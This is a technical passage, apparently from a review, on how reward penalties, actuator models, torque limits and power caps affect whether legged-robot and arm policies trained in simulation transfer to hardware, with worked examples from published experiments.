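The penalties were weaker at the start of training so that the policy wouldn't learn to stand still. Hwangbo and colleagues multiplied every term except those for the task itself by a factor that started at 0.3 and rose toward 1. By their formula, the factor reaches about 0.77 after 500 training updates and 0.94 after 1,000. Bjelonic and colleagues started their penalties on energy and foot landing speed at zero, and these typically reached half strength after 500 updates.

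The weights have no natural values. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) also trained an ANYmal with an actuator network and ran the policy on the robot. Its torque weight is 0.00002, and its reward for perfect tracking is 1.5 points per second. The penalty for a joint at 40 Nm is therefore about 2% of the reward for perfect tracking, compared with 200% under the 2019 weights.

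There is also no obvious rule for adapting a penalty weight to another robot. Rudin and colleagues reduced the torque penalties for the smaller Unitree A1. Bjelonic and colleagues use the same energy penalty weight for Tytan and ANYmal, which both have a mass of about 52 kg, but one eight times larger for the 4 kg Minimal. Their penalty is measured in watts, and a small robot uses less power.

### Which errors does each penalty cover?

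| Penalty | Errors it can keep a policy away from | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Torque | Strength, at high torque; some overheating | Timing, friction, offset |
| Joint speed | Strength, at high speed; friction that grows with speed | Timing of small corrections, constant friction, offset |
| Acceleration, action rate, torque change | Timing, for fast commands; springs and flexing parts that fast motion excites | Delay itself, strength during steady effort, constant friction, offset |
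| Mechanical power | Strength, when torque and speed are both high; battery drain | Timing, heat while holding still, offset |
| Resistive heating | Overheating; strength, at high torque | Timing, friction, offset |
| Joint limit | Breakage at the end stops | Timing, strength, friction, offset |

The penalties work best on errors that grow with effort or speed, because the policy can avoid those errors by using less effort or moving more slowly. The table lists joint offset in the right-hand column of every row and never lists constant friction in the middle column.

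An energy penalty only loosely matches physical limits. It is proportional to power, so 3,000 W for a tenth of a second adds the same total penalty as 300 W for a full second. ANYmal's battery supplies at most 32 A at about 48 V, or roughly 1,500 W. The 300 W load is well within that limit, but the 3,000 W burst is about twice what the battery can supply.

### What does a hard push cost on Tytan?

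Bjelonic and colleagues combine heat and mechanical power in a single penalty. It is the energy term in their reward with four terms, and because the units are watts, we can calculate what a given movement costs. The total power is

total = heat in all the motors + mechanical power + potential power

The formula above gives the heat. Positive mechanical power counts in full. Negative power counts at 30% for Tytan, because its drives return some energy to the battery, and not at all for ANYmal. If Tytan's hip brakes with 50 Nm at 5 rad/s, it absorbs 250 W and produces 238 W of heat. Subtracting 30% of the absorbed power, or 75 W, from the heat leaves a net 163 W that is still penalized.

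Potential power is weight times upward speed. When the 52.3 kg Tytan rises at 0.1 m/s, this adds about 51 W. The motors' mechanical power already includes the work of lifting, so the formula seems to count that work twice on a climb. On level ground the body rises and falls by the same amount, so the term averages to zero.

The penalty at each step is then

0.00016 × total power / (commanded speed² + 1)

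Perfect tracking earns 0.4 points per step. Here is what one hip joint costs at a commanded speed of 1 m/s:

| | 50 Nm at 5 rad/s | 140 Nm at 5 rad/s |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | 238 W | 1,867 W |
| Mechanical power | 250 W | 700 W |
| Total | 488 W | 2,567 W |
| Penalty per step | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Share of the highest tracking reward | 10% | 51% |

This example leaves out the other eleven joints. It assumes that the body isn't rising and that training has gone on long enough for the penalty to reach full strength. The formula covers heat in the coils but not magnetic losses or losses in the electronics, and it treats the coils' resistance as constant, although resistance rises as the motor warms up.

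Under the straight-line rule, the real hip can deliver only about 98 Nm at 5 rad/s. The simulator that Bjelonic and colleagues use has a torque-speed limit that blocks impossible torques. With an ideal actuator model, only the penalty would discourage the policy from using 140 Nm, and the extra 42 Nm would increase that penalty by about 0.09 points per step. If the extra torque raised the tracking reward by more than that, which is less than a quarter of the maximum tracking reward, the policy would get a higher total reward by using torque that the real motor can't produce.

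Avoiding a fall can justify a much larger penalty. A five-step (0.1-second) burst of 140 Nm incurs a penalty of about 1 point, which three steps of good walking offset. In simulation, a policy that prevents falls with impossible torque would score much better than one that falls.

Dividing the penalty by commanded speed reduces it for such bursts when the robot has to move fast. Bjelonic and colleagues include this division because energy losses grow roughly with the square of walking speed. At 3 m/s, the penalty for the 140 Nm push is 0.04 points per step instead of 0.21. But a simulated motor without a torque-speed limit is least accurate during fast movement.

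Some rewards also limit how much penalties can subtract. If penalties make the total reward negative, a policy can score higher by falling early to end the attempt. To prevent this, *Transformer Transformer* (2026), which designs robots and their movements together, sets any negative total to zero, and LeggedGym-Ex has a similar option that is on by default. In *Transformer Transformer*, perfect tracking earns 1 point and the weight on squared torque is 0.00005, so the total reaches zero when a single joint produces 141 Nm, and more torque doesn't reduce it further. If the robot is tracking badly and earns only 0.1 points, the total reaches zero at 45 Nm.

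A policy will still make a penalized movement whenever the task reward is large enough to outweigh the penalty. Raising the penalty's weight doesn't fully solve this. With ten times the energy weight, the penalty for Tytan's 140 Nm push would be about five times the highest tracking reward, so the push would rarely be worthwhile. But the penalty for the ordinary 50 Nm push would be 0.39 points, nearly the highest tracking reward, and the policy might score better by standing still. The penalty depends on how much power a movement uses, not on whether the real motor can deliver it.

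## Do penalties make policies transfer, and when do they fail?

Only hardware tests can show whether penalties help policies transfer. The best test is to train several policies in the same simulator, varying only the penalty, and run them all on the robot. The table tennis experiment with the muscle-driven arm did this for the penalty on changes in command, and the arm did much worse with the lighter penalty. But that simulator already contained actuator networks, so the experiment can't show how much a penalty helps without them.

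### The same simulator with and without a torque penalty

Peri, Perincherry and colleagues (*Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control*, 2025) ran a similar test on the Unitree Go2, although their aim was to save battery power. They trained policies to stand and walk in Isaac Lab on flat ground with standard domain randomization. One policy had no torque penalty, one had a penalty with a hand-tuned weight of 0.0002, and one used their method, PEGrad, which reduces torque without a penalty weight. All three did about equally well at the task in simulation.

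On the robot, each policy had to walk about 3.7 m at 0.5 m/s. The policy without a penalty could stand but didn't walk the full distance, and it made such large jumps that the researchers left it out of the walking measurements.

| Compared with Unitree's own controller | No penalty | Tuned penalty | PEGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery current, standing | 14% less | 41% less | 37% less |
| Torque, standing | 13% less | 37% less | 38% less |
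| Battery current, walking | Failed | 9% more | 13% less |
| Torque, walking | Failed | 2% more | 14% less |

So a torque penalty can determine whether a policy walks on hardware, even when the policies score about equally in simulation. The penalty was small. If all twelve joints produced 5 Nm, it would subtract 0.06 points, while perfect tracking of the commanded speed and turning rate earned 2.25. A penalty that small can't outweigh much task reward, but when two gaits earn nearly the same task reward, it determines which one the policy learns.

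All three policies also earned a reward for moving like the factory controller, and this didn't prevent the jumps.

The experiment doesn't show why the policy failed. The policy may have exploited simulated motors that were too strong or too quick, or it may have learned a gait with so little margin for error that any difference in the motors, floor or sensors would destabilize it. Running the failed policy in a simulator with an accurate motor model would help distinguish these explanations. Peri and colleagues don't report how many separately trained policies failed this way, so the failure could have come from one unlucky training run.

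### One energy penalty, three gaits

Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, replaced the usual list of effort penalties with a single one on mechanical power. Their robot was the Unitree A1, another small quadruped, and the reward was

survival bonus − 20 × forward speed error − (sideways speed)² − (turning rate)² − 0.04 × mechanical power

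They trained one policy for each of three target speeds, and a different gait emerged at each. The fastest gait was a bounce, in which the robot spent about half of each cycle in the air. The reward had no separate penalties for torque, changes in torque, joint speed or foot slip, but all four decreased during training.

| Gait | Target speed | Speed in simulation | Speed on the robot | Simulated energy per metre, compared with a conventional controller |
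|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.375 m/s | 0.353 m/s | 0.396 m/s | 65% less |
| Trot | 0.9 m/s | 0.970 m/s | 0.914 m/s | 47% less |
| Bounce | 1.5 m/s | 1.439 m/s | 1.714 m/s | 3% less |

The robot's feet touched the ground in the same order as in simulation, so the gaits transferred. The robot's speeds, averaged over three runs, matched less well. When bouncing, the real robot was 19% faster than the simulated one. If the simulated motor were simply too strong, the real robot would more likely have been slower.

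These runs can't show how much the penalty contributed to transfer, because all three policies used the same energy weight. The policies also relied on rapid motor adaptation (RMA), in which a second network estimates properties of the robot and its surroundings from recent motion. Training varied motor strength by up to 5% and also varied the PD gains, so the policies had practice with imperfect motors. The energy savings were measured in simulation and would need to be checked against the real robot's battery use.

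### Do easily modelled motors explain the success?

Penalties are probably part of the reason policies transfer to Unitree's small quadrupeds, but the motors also help. They are electric, with low gear ratios and no springs, and Hu and colleagues measured only 0.05 Nm of static friction in a Go1 motor. An ordinary simulated motor is already fairly close to the real one, at least at modest speeds.

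ANYmal's joints are much harder to simulate, and penalties have worked less well on it. The robot fell with the 2019 policy trained with ideal motors, despite penalties on torque and joint speed, and with the 2025 policy trained without a motor model, despite an energy penalty. A small penalty can determine which gait training produces when several score about equally in simulation, but it can't make up for heavy damping the simulator leaves out. If every gait that scores well in simulation depends on freely swinging legs, the robot may fall even with the gentlest one.

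This comparison spans different robots, controllers and rewards, so it is only suggestive. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz also had trouble transferring policies to the Go1 before they added an actuator network. Their final reward has fourteen penalties, including ones for torque, joint speed, acceleration and abrupt commands. They don't specify which of these the earlier policies had, so either missing penalties or poor motor modelling could explain the trouble. They also report that performance at high commanded speeds improved when they penalized abrupt commands more heavily than other projects do.

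### Four kilometres on one charge

To measure how their energy penalty affected battery use, Bjelonic and colleagues walked two robots around a 400 m running track at a commanded 1 m/s until the batteries were nearly empty. They compared the results with their group's earlier run, which used an older ANYmal and an actuator network.

| | ANYmal C (earlier run) | ANYmal D | Tytan |
|---|---|---|---|
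| Distance | 2,640 m | 4,120 m | 6,100 m |
| Average speed | 0.740 m/s | 0.850 m/s | 0.978 m/s |
| Average power | 723 W | 556 W | 504 W |
| Air temperature | 26 °C | 10 °C | 18 °C |
| Cost of transport | 1.86 | 1.27 | 0.97 |

The cost of transport (energy used divided by weight times distance, so lower is better) fell by 32% from ANYmal C to ANYmal D. The robot, the motor model and the reward all changed between the two runs, so we can't attribute the drop to the energy penalty alone.

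Bjelonic and colleagues attribute much of the saving to straighter knees, which support the body with less torque. They say the policy could use this posture because the fitted motor parameters removed the need to randomize the robot's dynamics. In their account, the energy penalty favored straighter knees and the accurate model made them safe to use. Tytan, which can't fully straighten its knees, used only about 11% less energy for locomotion than ANYmal D, even though its drives are more efficient.

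Some of the improvement came from walking faster. The computers, sensors and drive electronics use power even when the robot stands still, and they account for 0.74 of ANYmal D's 1.27. If ANYmal C's electronics draw the same power, they would add 0.85 at its slower pace, because each metre took longer. Speed would then explain 0.11 of the 0.59 drop, or nearly a fifth. The published breakdown uses 0.74 for both robots, so it counts this part of the saving as more efficient locomotion.

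The track experiment didn't include an ANYmal D policy retrained with the same fitted motors but a different energy weight, so the effect of the energy penalty can't be isolated.

### Running too fast for the penalties

Walking at 1 m/s uses only part of what the motors can do. *Actuator-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Shin, Song and colleagues, 2023) trained a policy without a torque-speed limit for KAIST Hound, a 45 kg quadruped built to run. The policy was then tested in the same simulator with the limit switched on. Below 3 m/s, the limit made no difference because the policy had stayed within the motors' range. From about 4 m/s, performance dropped, and the drop grew with speed.

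This is a direct check for exploitation, and it showed that part of the policy's reward at high speed depended on torques the motors couldn't deliver. Shin and colleagues' reward function penalizes torque, joint speed, acceleration and abrupt commands. If they also used it for this policy, the penalties kept the policy within the motors' range at moderate speeds but not at high ones.

The penalties also hindered fast running. Torque and joint speed rise as the robot runs faster, so the penalties rose too, and the policy followed the speed command less and less. The researchers responded by gradually raising the weights on tracking the commanded speed and turning rate. This made the penalties relatively weaker at high speeds, where a simulated motor without limits is least accurate.

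Shin and colleagues therefore relied on a limit in the motor model. It follows from the supply voltage:

−V ≤ (resistance / torque constant) × torque + speed / speed constant ≤ V

Unlike the straight-line rule, this limit also covers braking, when the two terms have opposite signs and the motor can produce more torque. A penalty on squared torque is the same for pushing and braking, although a running robot has to brake its legs hard at the end of every swing.

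The simulator reduced any impossible torque to the nearest one the motor could produce. With this limit, Hound ran at 6.5 m/s on a treadmill, a record for electric quadrupeds at the time. In *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report 13.2 m/s on a treadmill and 11.65 m/s outdoors with the 36.5 kg BlackPanther2. Their motor model includes both the voltage limit and the way torque levels off at high current. They conclude that accurate actuator modelling is important for preventing "non-physical policy exploitation".

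### The robot that stands still

Hwangbo and colleagues note that low penalties on torque and joint speed give unnatural motion, while high ones leave the robot standing still.

The reward of Fu and colleagues shows how this happens. They set the survival bonus to 20 times the target speed, so a robot that stands still gains the bonus and loses the same amount for its speed error. It ends up with zero. A robot that walks at exactly the target speed keeps the bonus and loses 0.04 points per watt. Walking is therefore worth more than standing only if

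mechanical power < 500 × target speed

At 0.9 m/s, the threshold is 450 W. If the published energies are in joules, the simulated trot used about 40 W, well below the threshold. With an energy weight of 0.4 instead of 0.04, the threshold would be 45 W, and small tracking errors could make standing still the better choice.

A torque penalty weight that works for one task may be too high for another. Peri and colleagues trained a simulated dog to run with several weights. Weights of 0, 0.001 and 0.01 gave similar task rewards, but with 0.1 the dog crawled. The same weight worked well when the task was walking.

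The usual remedy is to strengthen the penalties gradually during training, as Hwangbo and colleagues did. They explain that standing still is a local optimum, meaning that any small change from it lowers the reward. An untrained policy moves clumsily, so it is penalized for effort while earning little reward for speed. Weak early penalties let it learn to walk first, and stronger ones then refine a gait that already earns reward. The researchers chose the starting strength by watching whether the robot stood still during the first hundred or so training updates. They suspect that many other schedules would work equally well.

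Raising the penalty weights gradually helps training find a good gait, but it doesn't change which behavior scores highest under the final weights. If the final penalty makes every gait score lower than standing still, a gradual increase only delays the problem. The designer then has to reduce the final weight or increase the task reward, as Shin and colleagues did.

They also found that a policy could stand still for a reason unrelated to effort. When the commanded speed was far above the robot's current speed, accelerating risked a fall that would end the attempt, so standing was safer. Raising the command gradually over the first second addressed this. An engineer who sees a motionless robot may therefore need to change the commands rather than the penalties.

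### When saving energy conflicts with the task

Even a policy that walks can learn less well because the energy penalty can conflict with the task reward. Training calculates a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the network's weights. With an ordinary penalty, the program adds the task reward's gradient to the energy penalty's, and the two can partly cancel out.

Suppose a policy had only two adjustable numbers. Training would change them by (2, 0) to improve the task reward and by (−1, 1) to save energy. The sum of these changes is (1, 1), which makes half as much progress on the task as the first change alone.

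PEGrad, short for Projecting Energy Gradients, first removes the part of the energy step that lies along the task step:

adjusted energy step = energy step − [(energy step · task step) / (task step · task step)] × task step

In the example, this leaves (0, 1). Adding it to the task step gives (2, 1), so the policy makes full progress on the task and still saves some energy. The program also caps the adjusted energy step at the length of the task step, and this cap replaces the hand-tuned weight.

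The method requires separate estimates of future task reward and future energy use, and the calculation is exact only for very small steps. On simulated benchmarks, it reduced torque by an average of 64% compared with training without a penalty, with similar task performance. On the Go2, walking took 19.7% less current and 15.8% less torque than with the hand-tuned penalty, while standing took about the same.

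Outdoors, the savings in current were about 25% on concrete and 8% on grass, averaged over two trials. The robot sometimes walked more slowly than commanded on these surfaces, which may have affected the comparison. In the indoor comparison, the tuned penalty squares each joint's torque, while PEGrad uses the absolute torque, which better matches the current drawn. Some of the indoor saving may therefore come from using absolute torque rather than from the adjusted gradients.

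According to Peri and colleagues, Mahankali and others train one policy for the task alone and a second for both the task and low energy use. Whenever the second does worse at the task than the first, training puts more emphasis on the task.

Both methods prioritize the task, which is a weakness when the simulator is wrong. If an impossible torque makes the simulated robot follow its command better, PEGrad protects that gain as it would a real one. PEGrad can prevent unnecessary jumping because it removes effort that the simulated task doesn't need, but it isn't designed to give up task reward for caution. A heavy fixed penalty is sometimes safer because it does give up task reward.

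### Low torque by awkward means

A policy can also reduce a torque penalty in ways the designer didn't want. Peri and colleagues initially trained Go2 policies without the reward for imitating the factory controller. One policy raised the robot's body as high as possible, which lowered the torque at each step but left the legs little room to move, so the robot had to take short, rapid steps to match the commanded speed. Another policy moved two legs and dragged the others. The researchers considered some of these behaviors infeasible or unsafe to try on the robot.

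Straight legs really do support a robot with less torque, as ANYmal's straighter knees did on the running track, so a policy that learns to use them isn't necessarily exploiting the simulator. The torque penalty worked as written, but the reward left out other things the designers cared about.

However, short, rapid steps make delay more of a problem, so the torque penalty had reduced the policy's exposure to one kind of motor error but increased its exposure to another. A penalty on abrupt commands would discourage rapid steps, but the early rewards already included such a penalty.

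Peri and colleagues solved the problem by rewarding movement similar to the factory controller's. That works if a good controller already exists for the robot. They also suggest applying PEGrad repeatedly, with the goals in order of priority, but leave this for future work.

### Energy from the wrong simulator

The simulated torques used in an energy penalty can be far from the real ones. Deniz, Parsons and Auat Cheein (2026), in *Energy-Efficient Arm Reaching for a Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the seven-joint left arm of a Unitree G1 to reach for targets. Their training simulator made every joint reach its commanded speed within one 10 ms step, then calculated the torque needed for that movement. The reward subtracted 0.00005 times the squared torque.

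| | Training simulator | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Highest torque at any joint | 199 Nm | 20.9 Nm |
| Highest joint speed | 2.5 rad/s | 8.79 rad/s |
| Share of energy lost as heat in the coils | 87.6% | 46.1% |
| Average energy per successful reach | 98 J | 71.5 J |

The penalty at one joint was about 2 points for 199 Nm and 0.02 points for 20.9 Nm, so the largest penalties were for torques that never occurred on the robot. They were still too small to stop the policy from using those torques in simulation, since a successful reach earned 700 points.

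In the training simulator, heat in the coils accounted for most of the energy use, so a penalty on squared torque covered the main loss. On the robot, coil heat was less than half, and friction and mechanical work had larger shares. The simulator's speed limit didn't hold on the robot either, where the joints moved up to three and a half times faster than it allowed.

The robot used less energy than the simulator predicted, but Deniz and colleagues attribute most of this saving to softer controller gains and easier targets. They had tested the gains in a second simulator with more realistic motors, where raising the position gain from 30 to 400 for the same policy increased the average energy from 231 J to 1,025 J and the success rate from 42% to 56%. The torque penalty couldn't account for this difference, because the training simulator had no torque controller with those gains.

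A planner that followed smooth curves without accounting for energy used 22 J in the training simulator, while the policy used 98 J. The planner had the advantage of having the final joint angles in advance, but the difference still suggests that the penalty had little effect.

One possible response is a better energy formula. Deniz and colleagues fitted a detailed power model to measurements of the real arm, with a typical error of about 1 W, but used it only to evaluate the results. They suggest that putting it in the reward could save more energy. This would add the missing friction terms, but even an accurate formula gives the wrong energy if the simulator supplies a torque of 199 Nm, so the training simulator also needs realistic motors.

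Another response is to learn the robot's energy use from hardware data. Peri and colleagues describe work by Nai and others, who measured a robot's power consumption while a trained policy controlled it. They trained a network to predict the power, used its predictions as a penalty to refine the policy, and then repeated the process. This avoids much of the error in simulated energy, but one of the main reasons to use penalties was that they didn't require hardware data.

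A penalty can also target the motor's tracking error instead of energy. *Learning Variable Impedance Control for Contact Sensitive Tasks* (2019) penalizes the difference between the joint angle the policy commands and the angle the joint reaches at the next step. Its policy also chooses the controller's gain, so it can produce the same torque in many ways. For example, 10 Nm can come from a gain of 100 Nm/rad and an error of 0.1 rad, or from a gain of 10 Nm/rad and an error of 1 rad. When pushing off the ground, the policy trained without the penalty commanded angles far from the leg's actual path, and adding the penalty brought them much closer.

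This penalty favors commands that the simulated joint can follow, but the real joint may not be able to follow them. If the simulated motor responds faster than the real one, a command can incur almost no penalty in training and still be too fast for the robot. For a policy with a fixed gain, position error is roughly torque divided by gain, so the penalty would differ little from an ordinary torque penalty.

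### The price of caution

Penalties that stop a policy from exploiting the simulator's errors can also discourage movements that would work on the real robot. *Embodiment-conditioned Generalist Control for Multirotor Aerial Robots* (2026) increased the penalty on changes in command and relaxed the reward terms for position, velocity and turning rate for policies that would fly on real hardware. The paper found these changes important for reliable flight, but they reduced the policy's reward for correcting small tracking errors.

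ANYmal, a legged robot, reached 100% success at recovering from falls only after the researchers relaxed the constraints on joint speed. The constraints probably caused some failures because the robot has to swing its legs fast enough to roll its body over, and limiting joint speed limits the momentum available for the roll.

The designers had good reason to start cautiously. The recovery policy took about a week to develop, compared with two days for walking. Much of the extra time went into safety concerns that were difficult to express in the reward, such as hard impacts, fast-swinging legs and collisions with fragile parts. They learned which restrictions they could loosen by testing on the robot.

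The actuator network probably made it safer to loosen these constraints. With an ideal actuator model, loosening them could have let the policy rely more on torque that the real joints would deliver late or not at all.

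## What do working robots combine, and what do both approaches miss?

Every policy that Hwangbo and colleagues ran successfully on ANYmal was trained with both an actuator network and penalties. The penalty on abrupt commands partly made up for the network's weakness at high frequencies.

As a precaution, Hwangbo and colleagues also used the tanh function, which stays between −1 and 1, in the policy's hidden units. With an unbounded function, the policy's commands can become very large when the robot gets into a state that never came up in training. They warn that two policies with different activation functions can perform alike in simulation and very differently on the robot. Neither a better motor model nor a penalty would fix this, because both affect only the states that come up in training.

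Two later projects combine more methods. Fey and colleagues trained a Unitree B2 quadruped with an arm on its back, and *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* used one reward for both ANYmal D and the two-legged TRON1.

| | ANYmal (2019) | B2 with arm | ANYmal D | TRON1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor model | Actuator network | Legs: ordinary model; arm: learned corrections (UAN) | Actuator network | Equations with fitted parameters |
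| Limits on simulated torque | None described | Torque-speed limit; power cap for the arm | Torque-speed limit | Torque-speed limit |
| Motor properties randomized | None | Delay; gains and maximum torque of the legs | Delay | Delay, gains, rotor inertia |
| Main effort penalties | Torque, speed, changes in torque | Power, abrupt commands, joint limits | Torque, speed, acceleration, abrupt commands, closeness to limits | Same as ANYmal D |

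In both later projects, the joints with a neural network had the least randomization. Fey and colleagues varied the legs' D gains by up to 50% and their maximum torque by up to 10%, but left the arm's joint properties fixed.

They also trained the policy on ordinary walking and reaching before rewarding it for throwing. In simulation, this policy threw the ball further than one trained from scratch and used less peak power in the legs. Training on ordinary movements first can therefore reduce effort without a heavier penalty.

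### A limit that no reward can outweigh

Both later projects clip torque inside the simulator, so a joint never gets more torque than the modelled motor could deliver at its present speed. Fey and colleagues apply a straight-line torque-speed limit when the motor drives the joint, and allow the full maximum torque when the motor brakes the joint.

The reward for ANYmal D and TRON1 also penalizes a joint once it passes 95% of its position limit, 90% of its speed limit or 80% of its torque limit. The researchers call these penalties "simulation fidelity" terms, because the simulation can become unrealistic near the limits.

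Suppose a jump needs 120 Nm from one of ANYmal D's joints for a tenth of a second, or five steps, although the joint's real maximum is 89 Nm. Without clipping, the torque penalty for those steps would be about 5 points. Standing at the goal for the last four seconds of an attempt earns 100 points, so if the jump is the only way to get there, the reward far exceeds the penalty. Clipping limits the joint to 89 Nm, so the jump fails in simulation and earns nothing, however large the reward for reaching the goal.

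But the policy can exploit a limit that is set too high. Suppose the battery voltage drops by an eighth, which lowers the top speed of Tytan's hip from 16.8 to 14.7 rad/s. At 8.4 rad/s, the straight-line rule still allows 70 Nm if it uses the old top speed, but the real hip can deliver only 60 Nm. A limit that is too low is safer but reduces performance.

Clipping also lets a policy command too much torque without a penalty. If a policy always commands 200 Nm and the simulated joint always delivers 70, the policy can time its movement around exactly 70 Nm. The real joint might deliver 60 or 80, depending on its battery and temperature, and the leg would arrive late or early. Clipping is therefore worth combining with two other measures. A penalty that starts at 80% of the torque limit keeps routine movements away from that limit, and varying the maximum torque during training stops the policy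 from relying on one value.

### One battery for twelve motors

Bjelonic and colleagues trained ANYmal to run in a simulator with fitted motor parameters. The robot reached about 4 m/s in simulation but only about 3 m/s in reality. It was slower in reality because it had reached the battery's 32 A limit, as their recording of the current shows.

If the computers, sensors and drive electronics use about 320 W, as they did on the running track, the battery's roughly 1,500 W leaves about 1,200 W for the motors, or 100 W for each of the twelve joints. Eight joints each delivering 40 Nm at 4 rad/s would exceed that total, needing 1,280 W before losses, even though each is within its own limit of about 47 Nm at that speed under the straight-line rule.

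A model of a single joint, however accurate, can't represent this limit because the limit depends on what the other joints are doing. This is true of both the 2019 actuator network and the fitted parameters.

An energy penalty doesn't enforce the battery's power limit either. If the running policy trained with the same reward as the walking one, exceeding that limit by 500 W at a commanded 4 m/s would have subtracted only 0.005 points per step, about 1% of the highest tracking reward.

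The appropriate remedy is a shared power limit in the simulator. Bjelonic and colleagues plan to identify limits on voltage and current and add them to their fitted model. They haven't shown how fast ANYmal would run after training with such a limit. It might still run at 3 m/s, or it might learn a gait that uses the available power better.

Fey and colleagues already use a shared limit for their arm. After they clip each joint's torque by its speed, they clip the arm's torques again so that

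sum over the arm's joints of |torque| × |speed| ≤ maximum power

They found by experiment that this helps keep the arm out of its manufacturer's protective state. They don't specify how they divide the reduction among the joints, but one simple way would be to scale all the torques by the same factor. If three joints used 300, 200 and 100 W and the limit on their total were 500 W, each would keep five sixths of its torque.

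The formula counts only mechanical power, so it omits the power the motors draw to hold a weight still. The energy formula that Bjelonic and colleagues use as a penalty includes resistive heating, so it would probably make a better power cap.

Fey and colleagues didn't put a similar cap on the legs. The throw evidently still worked, but the sled-pulling test went less well. The robot pulled a cart more than 10 m against 113 N of resistance, but moved one that needed 230 N only about half a metre. Fey and colleagues don't say why, though the motors, the battery or the feet's grip could have been the limit.

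### Guards on the hardware

A battery cutoff or protective shutdown prevents damage, but if it exists only on the robot, it creates another difference from the simulator. The policy learns to move without it, and then the robot slows down or stops mid-movement.

The joint-limit guard that Bjelonic and colleagues use avoids this because the same code runs in simulation and on the robot. Suppose a joint has a hard stop at 1 rad and a soft limit at 0.9 rad, and the policy commands 1.2 rad while the joint is at 0.95 rad. The guard moves the target back to 1.1 rad. With ANYmal's gain of 85 Nm/rad, this reduces the torque from the proportional term from about 21 Nm to 13 Nm.

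This kind of guard works well for a limit that the designer knows exactly and the robot can measure in time to react, such as a joint angle. It works less well for the strength of a link, because most robots cannot measure the stress in their structure.

### Broken links and hard landings

While Fey and colleagues were developing the athletic movements, two links of the Z1 Pro arm broke and a third bent slightly because the loads exceeded the strength of the material. In the original design, all the load at a joint passed through the motor, which was supported on only one side. The researchers added supports and bearings on the other side and replaced the most heavily stressed link with an aluminium square tube. These repairs changed the robot's masses and inertias, which then had to be updated in the simulator.

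A perfect motor model wouldn't have prevented this. The simulated links are rigid and can't break, so a more accurate motor model only lets the policy use more of the arm's real strength. Loads also rise quickly with speed. If the tip of the 74 cm arm swings around its base at 5 m/s, each kilogram at the tip needs an inward pull of about 34 N, and at 10 m/s it needs about 135 N.

The penalties didn't cover these loads well either. The published reward penalizes contact forces only at the feet. For lifting a dumbbell, Fey and colleagues added a penalty for bending the wrist, to avoid damaging the arm, and another for sudden changes in force at the gripper, so that the robot wouldn't slam the dumbbell into the ground. Penalizing the simulated forces and bending loads at each joint would be more direct. Fey and colleagues leave including structural limits in training to future work, and for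 throwing, the reinforced arm was the practical solution.

Landings put similar stress on legs. *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* ends an attempt when a thigh accelerates too hard while its foot is on the ground. The thresholds come from studies of dogs (60 m/s²) and humans (100 m/s²). The policy then loses 10 points plus any reward it could still have earned, so a hard landing is rarely worthwhile, even if it saves time.

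The policies learned to land more softly. ANYmal D touches down gently with a knee when it climbs off a platform, and TRON1 pulls in its landing leg to absorb the impact. The thresholds describe animals, though, so they don't guarantee that a particular robot will survive.

The researchers also warn that climbing with the knees may stress robots built to touch the ground only with their feet. The movement works on the real robot, so it isn't exploitation in the strict sense. But the simulator doesn't model damage, so training may favor a movement that would score much lower if the reward accounted for repairs.

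### Wear and heat build up slowly

Gear wear is harder to trace to a single movement than a broken link is. Bjelonic and colleagues penalize the speed of each foot as it lands, partly because a robot that brakes by hitting the ground wears out its gears. The penalty uses the foot's highest speed over the last three steps, presumably because the foot may already have slowed down when the simulator registers contact. A landing at 1 m/s subtracts 0.1 points, a quarter of the highest tracking reward for one step.

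Wear can also restrict the data available for a motor model. Bjelonic and colleagues tested sudden random joint movements on the 4 kg robot Minimal but avoided them on the larger robots to protect their transmissions.

Heat may take many minutes to build up, but training episodes are usually short. Hwangbo and colleagues used 6-second walking episodes, while ANYmal D's walk around the running track lasted 82 minutes. A motor that overheats after ten minutes would not overheat in a 6-second episode, even if the simulator included temperature.

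Longer episodes alone wouldn't solve this, because reinforcement learning usually gives less weight to rewards further in the future. In the 2019 walking policy, the weight halved every 5.77 seconds. A shutdown one minute later would get less than 0.1% of the weight of an immediate one, so training would do almost nothing to discourage it.

A penalty on resistive heating works better because it reduces the policy's reward immediately. But the penalty doesn't depend on the motor's temperature, so the same torque incurs the same penalty in a cold motor as in one about to shut down.

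Heat also makes a fitted motor model less accurate. The resistance of copper rises by about 20% when it warms by 50 °C, so the same torque produces about 20% more heat. At speeds where the supply voltage limits the current, the available torque falls by about a sixth. A policy trained with the cold motor's limit could depend on torque that the warm motor doesn't have. A designer could start each simulated attempt at a random motor temperature, adjust the resistance and torque limit to match, and give the policy a temperature reading. The robot would still need a guard that reduces torque when a motor gets too hot, and the simulator should include that guard.

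### Training for errors nobody has modelled

Some errors come from parts of the robot that a designer might not think to model. When Bjelonic and colleagues switched on the firmware's corrections for friction and uneven motor torque in one of Tytan's drives, the fitted inertia rose by 0.0081 kg·m², about half the drive's own inertia of roughly 0.0165 kg·m². They recommend using the same firmware settings for recording data and running the policy. This works for settings the designer knows about, but a robot may have others.

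*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2025) tries to prepare a policy for such errors without identifying them. An error in simulated mass, friction, motor strength or ground contact changes how the robot accelerates. Adding the right torques at the joints, and forces on the body, would produce the same change. Ordinary domain randomization covers only the changes that the simulator's parameters can produce. The new method generates a wider range:

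1. At the start of each attempt, the program gives a neural network random weights. It never trains this network.
2. At every step, the network receives the simulated robot's state, including its joint positions and speeds, the commanded torques and the contact forces at the feet.
3. The program adds the network's output to the simulation, up to 50 Nm at each joint and 80 N on the body.

Within one attempt, the same state always produces the same error. This resembles a real motor's friction more than random noise does, because noise changes from moment to moment and largely averages out. The researchers applied these torques to only half of the simulated robots, because otherwise the policy didn't learn a proper gait.

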